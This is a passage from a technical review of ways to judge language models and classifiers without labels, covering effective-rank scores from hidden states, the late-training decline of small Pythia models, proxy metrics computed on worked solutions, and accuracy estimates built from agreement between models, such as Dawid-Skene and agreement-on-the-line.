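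Computing a language model's loss takes one pass over the text. A score from hidden states needs the same pass and then an eigenvalue calculation, so it is worth computing only if it provides information that the loss doesn't. However, losses per token are not directly comparable between models that split text into different tokens, and a model can have a low loss on web pages without being good at mathematics.

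### Diff-eRank

Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-eRank*, proposed a score based on the idea that training removes redundant variation from a model's features. For one text, the calculation is:

1. Run the trained model and an untrained copy of the same design on the text, and take the last layer's hidden state for every token.
2. For each model, subtract the average hidden state and scale every vector to length 1.
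3. Compute the covariance matrix of these vectors and its effective rank. (The shares in the formula are then shares of eigenvalues.)
4. Subtract the trained model's effective rank from the untrained model's.

For a whole dataset, the method averages the entropies over the texts before taking the exponential. A higher Diff-eRank is supposed to mean a better model.

Wei and colleagues tested the score on OPT, a family of public models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The table shows their results on two multiple-choice benchmarks, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The loss column shows how much training reduced the loss, so higher is better.

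| Model | OpenBookQA accuracy | Loss reduction | Diff-eRank | PIQA accuracy | Loss reduction | Diff-eRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.6% | 5.73 | 1.41 | 61.9% | 6.47 | 4.65 |
| 1.3B | 33.2% | 6.14 | 2.14 | 71.4% | 6.93 | 6.29 |
| 2.7B | 37.0% | 6.20 | 2.34 | 73.3% | 7.00 | 6.77 |
| 6.7B | 36.0% | 6.26 | 2.28 | 75.6% | 7.08 | 6.95 |
| 13B | 36.6% | 6.24 | 3.03 | 76.7% | 7.07 | 7.27 |

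These figures give rank correlations with accuracy of 0.9 and 1.0 for Diff-eRank, and 0.6 and 0.9 for loss. But ranking the models by size gives 0.7 and 1.0, and Diff-eRank's lead on OpenBookQA depends on three models whose accuracies are within one percentage point of each other. Both tests also used labels, because the input texts combined each question with its correct answer. On ordinary text, Diff-eRank again rose with model size, as it did in two other model families.

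Diff-eRank depends heavily on the layer used. On a set of general texts, it rose in the last layer from 54 for the smallest OPT model to 90 for the largest. In the first layer it fell from 73 to 42, which would rank the five models in reverse order, and in the middle layer it followed no clear trend. Wei and colleagues argue that the last layer combines the information from all the others. That is reasonable, but they could also tell which layer to use because they already knew the order of the models.

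Width may also explain part of the trend. A wider untrained network can spread its hidden states over more directions, so its effective rank can fall further during training. If training reduced the effective ranks of two models from 60 and 100 to 10, the models would score 50 and 90, although their trained features would be equally compact.

Other favourable evidence offers only limited support for using geometric scores on language models. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a partial correlation of 0.75 between the effective dimension of a model's output features and its accuracy across 52 image classifiers. Its main result for text-generating models relates two geometric measures to each other. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds that better Llama models tended to have a lower intrinsic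 dimension in the last layer, but calls this a weak proxy for generalisation.

### Rank rises and falls during pretraining

Diff-eRank is higher when a model's effective rank after training is low, while RankMe, developed on image encoders, is higher when the effective rank is high. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that neither relationship with model quality holds throughout pretraining. They computed RankMe and the feature decay exponent for saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia, using the last token's hidden state in each of 15,000 passages of web text.

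The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank went through three phases. During the warm-up, while the learning rate was still increasing, the features collapsed into a few directions. The rank then grew by a factor of two to three, and later shrank again as variance concentrated in the leading directions.

The phases coincided with changes in what the models could do. During the expansion, the models' predictions came to resemble those of a simple lookup of short phrases in the training data, most closely near the end of the phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during the later contraction. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose in both phases.

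Within each run, checkpoints with lower rank tended to have higher SciQ accuracy. In six models, the correlation between RankMe and accuracy was between −0.62 and −0.89, and the correlation between the decay exponent and accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.84. These correlations are strong but hard to use. SciQ accuracy rises while the rank first grows and then shrinks, so two checkpoints from different phases can have the same rank and very different accuracy. The overall sign of the correlation may depend on how many checkpoints come from each phase. In runs where accuracy keeps rising, choosing the last checkpoint would also have worked well. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

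Li and colleagues also removed directions from the hidden states and tested the models again. Pythia-1B normally answers 83.8% of SciQ questions correctly. With only the ten directions of highest variance, it answered 22.5% correctly, about what guessing would give. With only those ten removed, it answered 84.9% correctly. They conclude that a score should use the full spectrum. The result also shows a weakness of effective rank, which depends heavily on the largest eigenvalues. Removing a few dominant directions should raise effective rank considerably, but it hardly changed the model's accuracy.

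A simplified model with a linear feature extractor reproduced the three phases, but only when some tokens were much more common than others and the features had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. When either condition was missing, the effective rank kept growing. How effective rank changes during training may therefore depend on the token frequencies in the training data as well as on how much the model has learned.

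### Post-training moves the scores in both directions

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining. Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, through three stages of this further training. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers both raised it. The last stage, reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, lowered it.

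Each stage is meant to improve the model, so a change in rank in one direction cannot simply mean progress. Whether a model is better can also depend on how people use it, as the last stage shows. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before this training when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256, probably because its answers had become less varied.

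Scores computed from the weights can fail to detect post-training. *GRRR* (2026) compared weight matrices before and after many rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and found that their singular values had barely changed, even when the models behaved differently. Training mainly changed the singular vectors. A score based only on singular values would therefore be nearly the same for a pretrained model and for the post-trained versions that users talk to.

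### Why did small Pythia models get worse?

The best-known case for a link between geometry and quality comes from Pythia, a set of models whose developers published many checkpoints from each training run. Small Pythia models get worse late in training, a problem called saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found it in models with up to 410 million parameters. For Pythia-160M, they compared the checkpoint with the lowest loss and the final one:

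| Measure | Lowest-loss checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| StoryCloze accuracy | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Easy accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |

Keeping the last checkpoint would have lowered the SciQ score by 6.2 points. The loss on 50,000 tokens of text like the training data already showed the decline, so avoiding this did not require a geometric score.

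Godey and colleagues, who were trying to explain the decline, found that the singular values of the output matrix became steadily more even during training, then abruptly became uneven, with one value far above the rest. The hidden states of different texts also suddenly became more alike. Both changes happened at about the time performance fell. Effective rank would have been close to its maximum just before the singular values became uneven, so a high value would not have warned of the decline.

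Their explanation is the softmax bottleneck. If the hidden states for many contexts are stacked into a matrix H with d columns, the model's scores for all possible next tokens are HWᵀ, where W is the output matrix. The rank of HWᵀ cannot exceed d, so a narrow model cannot match the true next-token probabilities if they vary in more ways than that. To test this, Godey and colleagues froze several larger models and trained new output matrices of limited rank for them. Performance became noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model.

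In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) studied how layers settle during training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Layers settled sooner in the larger models. After 20% of training, the similarity between the feed-forward layers' outputs and their final outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.8 in the largest model but only about 0.5 in the two smallest. Attention layers whose weights kept a high effective rank tended to settle early, with correlations between the two from 0.73 to 1.00. For feed-forward weights, the same correlation fell from 0.63 in the smallest model to 0.11 in the largest. These figures describe how soon a layer reaches its final state, not whether that state is good.

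### A counterexample to the rank explanation

Both studies tracked models over the course of training only for Pythia. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained their own models to test whether low rank causes saturation. One of these, OLMo-14M, had the same configuration as Pythia-14M except that its attention and feed-forward steps ran in sequence rather than in parallel.

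Towards the end of training, Pythia-14M's loss rose and the effective rank of its output matrix dropped sharply. Neither happened in OLMo-14M. Training the same design on fewer tokens with a smaller batch size gave a much lower effective rank, but the loss still did not rise.

So low rank is not enough to cause saturation. A narrow network is not enough either, since the other models in the study had between 64 and 768 features, all below the threshold of 1,000, and none showed saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues also say that low rank is unnecessary for saturation, but their experiments do not establish this because they include no model that saturates while keeping a high rank.

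How quickly the rank drops may matter more than how low it gets. The rank fell abruptly in Pythia-14M but gradually in the healthy model with low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's parallel design is partly responsible, and they found that its output matrix had a much larger spectral norm than those of their own models. A sudden fall in rank could therefore be a reason to inspect a run, although a developer who tracks the loss would notice the problem anyway.

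### Results from 108 controlled models

The full study covers 108 OLMo-style models, 18 at each of six sizes from 4 million to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings). Kulkarni and colleagues trained them on 8 to 128 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. They varied the batch size (32 to 512), the weight decay (0.01 to 0.5), the learning rate, and how far the learning rate fell by the end of training. They expressed the effective rank of the output matrix as a percentage of its maximum.

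The best models often had a high effective rank, but the worst models were not those with the lowest. Effective rank also varied widely among models with similar loss, from 40% to 80% for the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% for the smallest models with a loss around 6.5.

The next table gives the rank correlation between effective rank and several kinds of loss. A negative value means higher effective rank goes with lower loss. The last column gives the correlation with the training settings held fixed.

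| Loss measured on | Raw correlation | With settings fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Program code, out-of-distribution | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| Mathematical text, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | −0.18 |
| Text like the training data, after quantization | −0.69 | −0.21 |
| Program code, after quantization | −0.66 | −0.22 |

Most of the apparent predictive value in effective rank's raw correlations disappears once the settings are fixed, and only the two quantization results remain statistically significant. (A second analysis in the paper gives −0.26 instead of −0.13 for the first row.) Adding effective rank to a prediction based on model size, compute and number of tokens never explained more than about two additional percentage points of the variation in loss.

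The effective rank of the hidden states was no better as a predictor. Its raw correlation with loss on text like the training data was 0.77, so a higher rank went with a worse model, the opposite of the result for the output matrix. With the settings fixed, the correlation was −0.12. The average cosine between rows of the output matrix and two measures of how evenly those rows spread over directions were also unreliable predictors.

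Text loss was the better guide to out-of-distribution performance. Models with a lower loss on text like the training data also had a lower loss on program code, and the relationship was nearly linear. Neither effective rank nor pretraining loss reliably predicted which models would learn Python code best when fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, the models with low weight decay, whose output matrices had collapsed most, tended to keep the lowest loss on the original kind of text.

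### Batch size and weight decay as common causes

Effective rank can correlate with performance without affecting it, because some training settings change both. Larger batches gave a higher rank at every model size. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to token frequency. In a small batch, common tokens dominate each update and push the rows of the output matrix in similar directions. A large batch averages over a larger number of rare tokens, which spreads the rows out.

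Unlike the rank, the loss first fell as batch size increased and then rose again. For example, batch sizes of 32, 128 and 512 might give ranks of 50%, 65% and 80%, and losses of 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0. Going from 32 to 128 improves both measures, but choosing the model with the highest rank would mean choosing a batch size of 512, even though 128 gives the lowest loss.

Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, because it keeps any one direction from dominating. The models with 4 and 8 million parameters reached their lowest loss with weak decay, while larger ones benefited from somewhat more. Ending training with a relatively high learning rate raised the rank but worsened the loss.

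Models trained on more tokens had both a higher rank and a lower loss, which helps to explain the raw correlation. However, the team increased the batch size along with the number of tokens to keep training times manageable, so this comparison cannot show how much of the rise in rank came from the extra data.

A design choice can also make the effective rank misleading. Some models use a single matrix to embed input tokens and predict output tokens, instead of two. At 4 million parameters, sharing the matrix raised the effective rank from 49% to 56% but worsened the loss from 6.68 to 6.78. At 75 million, it raised the rank from 85% to 88% and improved the loss slightly, from 4.62 to 4.59.

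### Damage from quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. Effective rank was more useful here. In the smallest models, loss after quantization rose almost steadily as rank fell. Quantization severely damaged some of these models, which had been trained with low weight decay and had extremely low rank. Their text loss was good before quantization, so it would not have predicted the damage.

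The effect was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million. The correlations in the table are also small, and they use the loss after quantization rather than the increase in loss that quantization caused, so they partly reflect how good each model was before quantization. The paper's appendix describes the least affected models as having lower rank, which contradicts the main text. A very low rank is a reason to test a small model after quantization, but it doesn't show how much damage to expect.

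### Scoring models on worked solutions

Text loss works best among models with similar training. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested it on 18 reasoning models from several families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They ranked the models by loss on 10 million tokens of web text and compared this ranking with accuracy on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The average rank correlation was only 0.36. If loss and accuracy both roughly follow bell curves, this means loss puts about 62% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

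Their alternative does not use the geometry of the features. It measures how well a model follows someone else's solution to a problem from the target task. The model reads the problem and the solution, and at each token one records statistics such as whether the actual token was among the model's top choices, how uncertain the model was, and how much probability it gave to a wrong token. A weighted average then combines the positions:

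score = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

Here mₜ is the statistic at token t and wₜ is its weight. Suppose a model's first choice matches the solution at two of three positions. With equal weights, the score is 0.67. If weighting by the model's uncertainty gives the two matches 0.1 each and the miss 0.8, the score is 0.2. Ten statistics and eight weightings give 80 such scores, all from one pass over the text.

The best choice among the 80 depends on the task, so Patel and colleagues learned it from known results. The method needs the following:

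- Problems from the target task, each with a written solution. The team used step-by-step solutions by three strong open models, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B. They scored only the last 1,000 tokens and did not remove solutions with wrong answers.
- Measured accuracy on other tasks. In each test, the team chose or fitted a score using four benchmarks and about 11 of the 18 models, and then ranked all 18 models on the other two benchmarks.

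A single score chosen in this way reached an average correlation of 0.54, a combination of three reached 0.78, and a linear combination of all 80 reached 0.81, which means it put about 81% of pairs in the right order. This is a large improvement over text loss, but the method still needs labels, because measuring accuracy on the four benchmarks requires correct answers. The solutions also often contain an answer to the question, though it is sometimes wrong.

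A new user should expect a result below 0.81. The models used to choose the score were also among those it ranked, though on different tasks. Half of the 18 models are based on Qwen3, and one of the three models that wrote the solutions is closely related to it, which might favour models with a similar style. The main comparison also leaves out the simplest baseline, the number of parameters.

A second experiment used small models of at most 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 training datasets would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. The best of the 80 scores ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly, using about one hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train a full-size model. Testing small models directly took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach similar accuracy.

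The scores also helped to forecast accuracy at the end of a training run. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of OLMo-3-7B and predicted its accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with the new scores, 5.9 with text loss and 5.5 with training time alone. The new scores gave the smallest error on five of the ten benchmarks. As before, fitting the curves required measured accuracy, in this case from the early checkpoints.

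### How far do results on small models carry?

The strongest evidence against effective rank comes from models with at most 75 million parameters, and the relationship may change with size. Kulkarni and colleagues also computed the correlation between rank and loss separately for each size, holding the other settings fixed. The correlation was close to zero at 4 and 8 million parameters, around −0.24 from 16 to 40 million, and −0.48 at 75 million, the only statistically significant value. They suggest that the smaller models were more often trained with batches that were too large, which keeps rank high but hurts performance. With only 18 models at each size, this is weak evidence that the correlation strengthens with scale, but the results don't show that rank is useless in a model a thousand times larger.

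There may also be less variation to measure in large models, since batch size changed the effective rank only slightly in the study's larger models. The proposed cause of saturation applies mainly to narrow networks. Models with billions of parameters typically have several thousand features, well above the threshold of about 1,000, so the collapse in small Pythia models gives little reason to expect one in models of that size.

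The favourable results extend to larger models, up to 12 billion parameters for Li and colleagues and 13 billion for Diff-eRank. Researchers have tried the free energy of the last layer on still larger Qwen models, but only six. Exposing the common causes in small models required varying the training settings independently. None of these studies did that at large scale, which would mean training many large models from scratch. Until someone does, a user choosing between large checkpoints from one training recipe has better grounds for trusting text loss than effective rank. For models from different families, the low correlation that Patel and colleagues found is a reason not to rely on text loss either.

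## Can agreement between models replace labels?

Someone with several candidate models can compare their answers to the same unlabelled inputs. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. Measuring it doesn't require access to the models' weights or features, so it also works for models available only through a chat window.

Agreement alone does not determine accuracy, because two models that always agree may both be right or both be wrong. Every method based on agreement therefore adds an assumption about how the models' errors are related.

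### Accuracy from independent errors

The oldest assumption is that models make errors independently. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene based a statistical method on it in 1979, and an example with three models answering yes-or-no questions is enough to show why the method works.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the models' accuracies. Models 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with independent errors their agreement is

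a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This can be rearranged as

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Write c₁₂ for the left side, and c₁₃ and c₂₃ for the same quantity in the other two pairs. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels models 2 and 3:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose the three models have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The agreements are then 0.74 for models 1 and 2, 0.66 for models 1 and 3, and 0.62 for models 2 and 3, so the values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For model 1, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so p₁ is 0.9. The same calculation, which uses no labels, gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two models.

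Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreements as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because the formula gives only the square of 2p − 1. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) resolves this by assuming that most models do better than chance. It also uses logical constraints between questions. For example, if one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one must be wrong.

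With more than three models, one can use all the pairs at once. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, code the answers as +1 and −1 and compute the covariance between every two models. They assume independent errors within each class, which allows a model to be better at recognising one class than the other. The covariance of models i and j is then

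(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)

Here πᵢ is model i's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, and b is the difference between the shares of the two classes in the data. Apart from its diagonal, the covariance matrix equals a rank-one matrix whose leading eigenvector is proportional to the values of 2π − 1, so sorting that eigenvector's entries ranks the models. The covariances alone do not give the accuracies, because b is unknown. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, proved that one can estimate the accuracies by also using the joint covariance of three models at a time.

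Dawid and Skene's method estimates the models' accuracies and the labels together. It starts with a guess at the labels, usually the majority answer, and estimates each model's accuracy on each class from it. It then recomputes the labels by a weighted vote and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A model with the same accuracy p on both classes gets a weight proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), so a model with an accuracy of 0.9 (weight 2.20) outvotes two models with 0.7 (weight 0.85 each). Parisi and colleagues point out that the procedure can settle on a poor solution if the first guess is bad, and that their eigenvector usually gives a better first guess than the majority answer.

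### What shared errors do to the estimate

Now suppose models 1 and 2 share some of their errors. Their accuracies are still 0.9 and 0.8, but both are wrong on 8% of the questions instead of 2%. This raises their agreement from 0.74 to 0.86. Model 3 still errs independently, so its agreement with each of them stays the same.

| Model | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
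|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The method treats the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it overrates the two models that share errors and underrates the third. The data usually don't reveal this mistake, because some set of three accuracies fits nearly any three agreement rates. The formula would return an impossible accuracy, above 1, only if models 1 and 2 agreed on more than 87.5% of the questions.

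Models with no training data or design in common can still share errors, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose all models are right on the easy half of the inputs and each has an independent 60% chance of being right on the hard half. Their true accuracy is 80%. Any two of them agree on 76% of the inputs, so the formula gives an accuracy of 86%.

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, studied a contest on detecting DNA mutations, to which laboratories around the world had submitted more than 100 classifiers. Using the true labels that the organisers had released for one dataset, they found that the errors were closely related within groups of classifiers.

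They look for such groups without labels, which requires at least four models. If the example includes a fourth model with an accuracy of 0.75 and all errors are independent, the products c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ are all 0.096. When models 1 and 2 share errors, the first product rises to 0.144 and the others don't change. The mismatch shows that some errors are related, but telling whether the dependent pair is 1 and 2 or 3 and 4 requires a fifth model. Jaffe and colleagues add up such mismatches for every pair, use the totals to cluster the models, and assume independence only between clusters.

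Parisi and colleagues studied a "cartel" of classifiers that all tend toward the same wrong answers. Their weighted voting method resists a cartel only if the cartel is small. Neural networks trained on similar data are more likely to form one large cartel, so assuming that their errors are independent is a poor default when comparing checkpoints.

### Two runs disagree about as often as either is wrong

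Two training runs of the same network on the same data seem especially likely to share errors. In principle, two runs that are each wrong on a share ε of the inputs could disagree on anything from none of them to 2ε. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported in 2020 that networks trained on separate datasets disagree on a share close to ε. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this also nearly holds when both runs use the same data. They trained ResNet18 networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and varied what differed between the runs:

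| Difference between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When the networks were trained on the same images, disagreement underestimated the error by about three points. Disagreement also tracked the differences between networks of varying width, depth and batch size, with Kendall's tau generally above 0.85. This correlation was partly due to mixing networks trained with and without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). Within either group, tau was around 0.6.

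### The proof from calibration

Jiang and colleagues explain the result by the calibration of the ensemble, which is the set of all possible training runs. The ensemble is calibrated if the share of runs that give an answer matches how often that answer is correct. For example, if 80% of runs answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog" on each picture in a group, then 80% of those pictures should show cats.

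The proof for two classes is short. It starts with all inputs for which a share q of the runs predicts the first class.

1. Two randomly chosen runs disagree if one votes for the first class and the other for the second. The probability is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
2. By calibration, a share q of these inputs belongs to the first class, and a random run is wrong on them with probability 1 − q.
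3. The remaining share 1 − q belongs to the second class, and a random run is wrong on them with probability q.
4. The expected error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, the same as the disagreement.

For the cat pictures, a run's error rate and its rate of disagreement with another run are both 32%. The two rates are equal for every value of q, so they are also equal over the whole dataset. They match because, in a calibrated ensemble, the true label behaves like the vote of one more run.

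The proof extends to any number of classes, and Jiang and colleagues also show that the gap between error and disagreement cannot exceed a certain measure of calibration error. This bound is loose. For runs that differed only in their starting weights, the calibration error was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030. The theorem is about averages over many runs, and Jiang and colleagues find it surprising that error and disagreement are so close for a single pair.

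Networks have also been tested on new kinds of images using PACS, a dataset that shows the same seven classes as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. When the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, their disagreement roughly matched their error for all but three combinations of training and test style: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. A user who doesn't know which combinations fail cannot tell whether low disagreement means low error.

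Developers usually publish only one run, so someone choosing a published checkpoint often has no second run to compare it with. The user can fine-tune the checkpoint twice, as in the PACS test, but this requires labelled training data and estimates the quality of the fine-tuned model rather than the published checkpoint.

### Checking calibration takes labels

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the argument is circular. Disagreement can replace labels if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, but checking calibration requires labels for that data, and anyone who has those labels could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper, though they think calibration may be safe to assume on data like the training data.

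Kirsch and Gal also give a much shorter proof, which makes the assumption easier to see. The expected disagreement equals the error that the ensemble would have if its own probabilities were correct. When the model is badly calibrated, the disagreement can be far from the true error. For example, if 70% of certain inputs belong to class A but only 20% of the runs vote for A, two runs disagree with probability 0.32. The true error is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, almost twice as large.

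To test whether calibration holds where it matters, they trained 25 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same classes. On both datasets, all three calibration measures got worse as they included inputs on which the models disagreed more. Calibration was also worse overall on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10.

Test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off even as calibration, the proposed explanation for the relationship, got worse. Disagreement may therefore be useful in practice, but the theorem cannot guarantee that it will be useful on new data.

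### The agreement-on-the-line algorithm

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate out-of-distribution accuracy without assuming that disagreement equals error. Earlier researchers had noticed that if many models face the same change of data, plotting their out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy often gives a straight line. Finding that line normally requires labels for both kinds of data. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks, which can be measured without labels, often follows almost the same line.

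Their simpler algorithm, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled in-distribution data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the in-distribution inputs and on the unlabelled new inputs.
3. Transform all these shares with the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. This makes the relationship straighter.
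4. Fit a line that predicts the transformed out-of-distribution agreement from the in-distribution agreement.
5. If the points lie close to the line, put each model's transformed in-distribution accuracy into the same equation and convert the result back into a percentage.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each model's agreement with the others on the new data. For every pair of models, the line gives an equation for the average of their two unknown accuracies (after the transformation). Solving these equations together gives an estimate for each model, which requires at least three models.

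For example, the agreement line for CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set built to resemble CIFAR-10, has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a transformed accuracy of 1.645, so its predicted transformed accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

The algorithm still needs labels because it uses the line to estimate accuracy on the new data from the models' accuracies on in-distribution data. Measuring those accuracies for a supervised classifier requires labelled data like its training set. A checkpoint pretrained without labels has no such accuracy until someone adds a classifier and trains it for a task.

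### How accurate are the predictions?

Baek and colleagues tested at least 150 networks on most of the datasets, and 50 on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set. The second column below shows how much of the variation in agreement the line explains. The last two columns show the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points. Raw agreement means using the agreement between models as the estimate of their accuracy.

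| New data | Fit of the agreement line (R²) | Error of ALine-D | Error of raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 |

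On the last two datasets, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line, and the estimates were off by about five points. Users can see from the poor fit that the estimates may be unreliable, which is an advantage over methods that give no sign of failing. A method based on confidence thresholds was somewhat better on ImageNetV2, with an error of 1.14 points, but was off by about 12 points on each of those two datasets.

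However, the agreement line can fit well and still give a wrong estimate of accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, another re-creation of CIFAR-10, the agreement line has an R² of 0.996 and a slope of 0.839, but the accuracy line has a slope of 0.768. For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the agreement line predicts 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. Someone without labels would see only the close fit and trust an estimate that is four points too high.

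The method also works on checkpoints from one training run, with an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2. But it helps little in choosing between checkpoints. If accuracies on the old and new data lie on a rising line, the best checkpoint on the old data is also the best on the new data, and the user already knows which one that is. Agreement helps the user check whether this ranking is likely to carry over and estimate how much accuracy the chosen model will lose.

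### Why the lines can differ

Baek and colleagues offer no proof that the two lines must match, and other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, did not show the same match. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) mathematically analysed a simpler model, a two-layer network in which training changes only the second layer and leaves the first at its random starting weights. The inputs are normally distributed, and their spread in different directions changes between the old and the new data. The network predicts a number, so error and disagreement are average squared differences.

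When the network has more hidden units than training examples and no regularization, disagreement on the new data is an exact linear function of disagreement on the old data. Error follows a line with the same slope, but its intercept can differ. For two networks trained on the same examples, the disagreement line has an intercept of zero. If both slopes are 2 and the error line has an intercept of 0.05, a network with an error of 0.10 on the old data will have an error of 0.25 on the new data, but the estimate from the disagreement line would be 0.20.

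The lines are only approximate with regularization, and there is no line when the networks have fewer hidden units than training examples. There is also no line when the two networks share their random first layer and differ only in their training examples, so it matters how the models came to differ.

Measures of agreement also cannot detect a change that affects only the labels. If a hospital adopts a stricter definition of a tumour, the models' answers to the same scans stay the same, and so does their agreement, but their accuracy changes. Lee and colleagues tested random-feature models on Camelyon17 and on distorted pictures from Tiny ImageNet, and found that disagreement followed a line but error showed no clear linear trend. They attribute this to a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. The deep networks that Baek and colleagues tested on Camelyon17, however, showed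 no linear trend in either accuracy or agreement.

### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Du, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling*, used agreement between models to estimate how well language models extract key phrases from survey responses. They measured quality by F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly extracted phrases. For each of ten languages, they fine-tuned the language model XLM-R four times with different random seeds and measured how often the four versions extracted the same phrases. They then fitted a line relating agreement to F1 in nine languages and used it to predict F1 in the tenth. Unlike the agreement-on-the-line method, this method fits the line to labelled results from other languages.

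The predictions for XLM-R were off by an average of 2.5 points. For Curie, a version of GPT-3 that the team also fine-tuned, the average error was 2.1 points on European languages but 12.9 points when the comparison included Asian ones. In Japanese, the predicted F1 was 0.45 and the true value was 0.16. For GPT-4, which received 100 examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning, the average error was 9.4 points. The paper's conclusion gives an average error of 1.91 points, which matches none of these results.

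Du and colleagues also treated GPT-4's answers as correct labels, which underestimated XLM-R's F1 by 10 to 31 points. In English, GPT-4 had an F1 of only 0.43 against human labels, compared with 0.71 for XLM-R. XLM-R lost points wherever it was right and GPT-4 was wrong.

### Ranking language models by consensus

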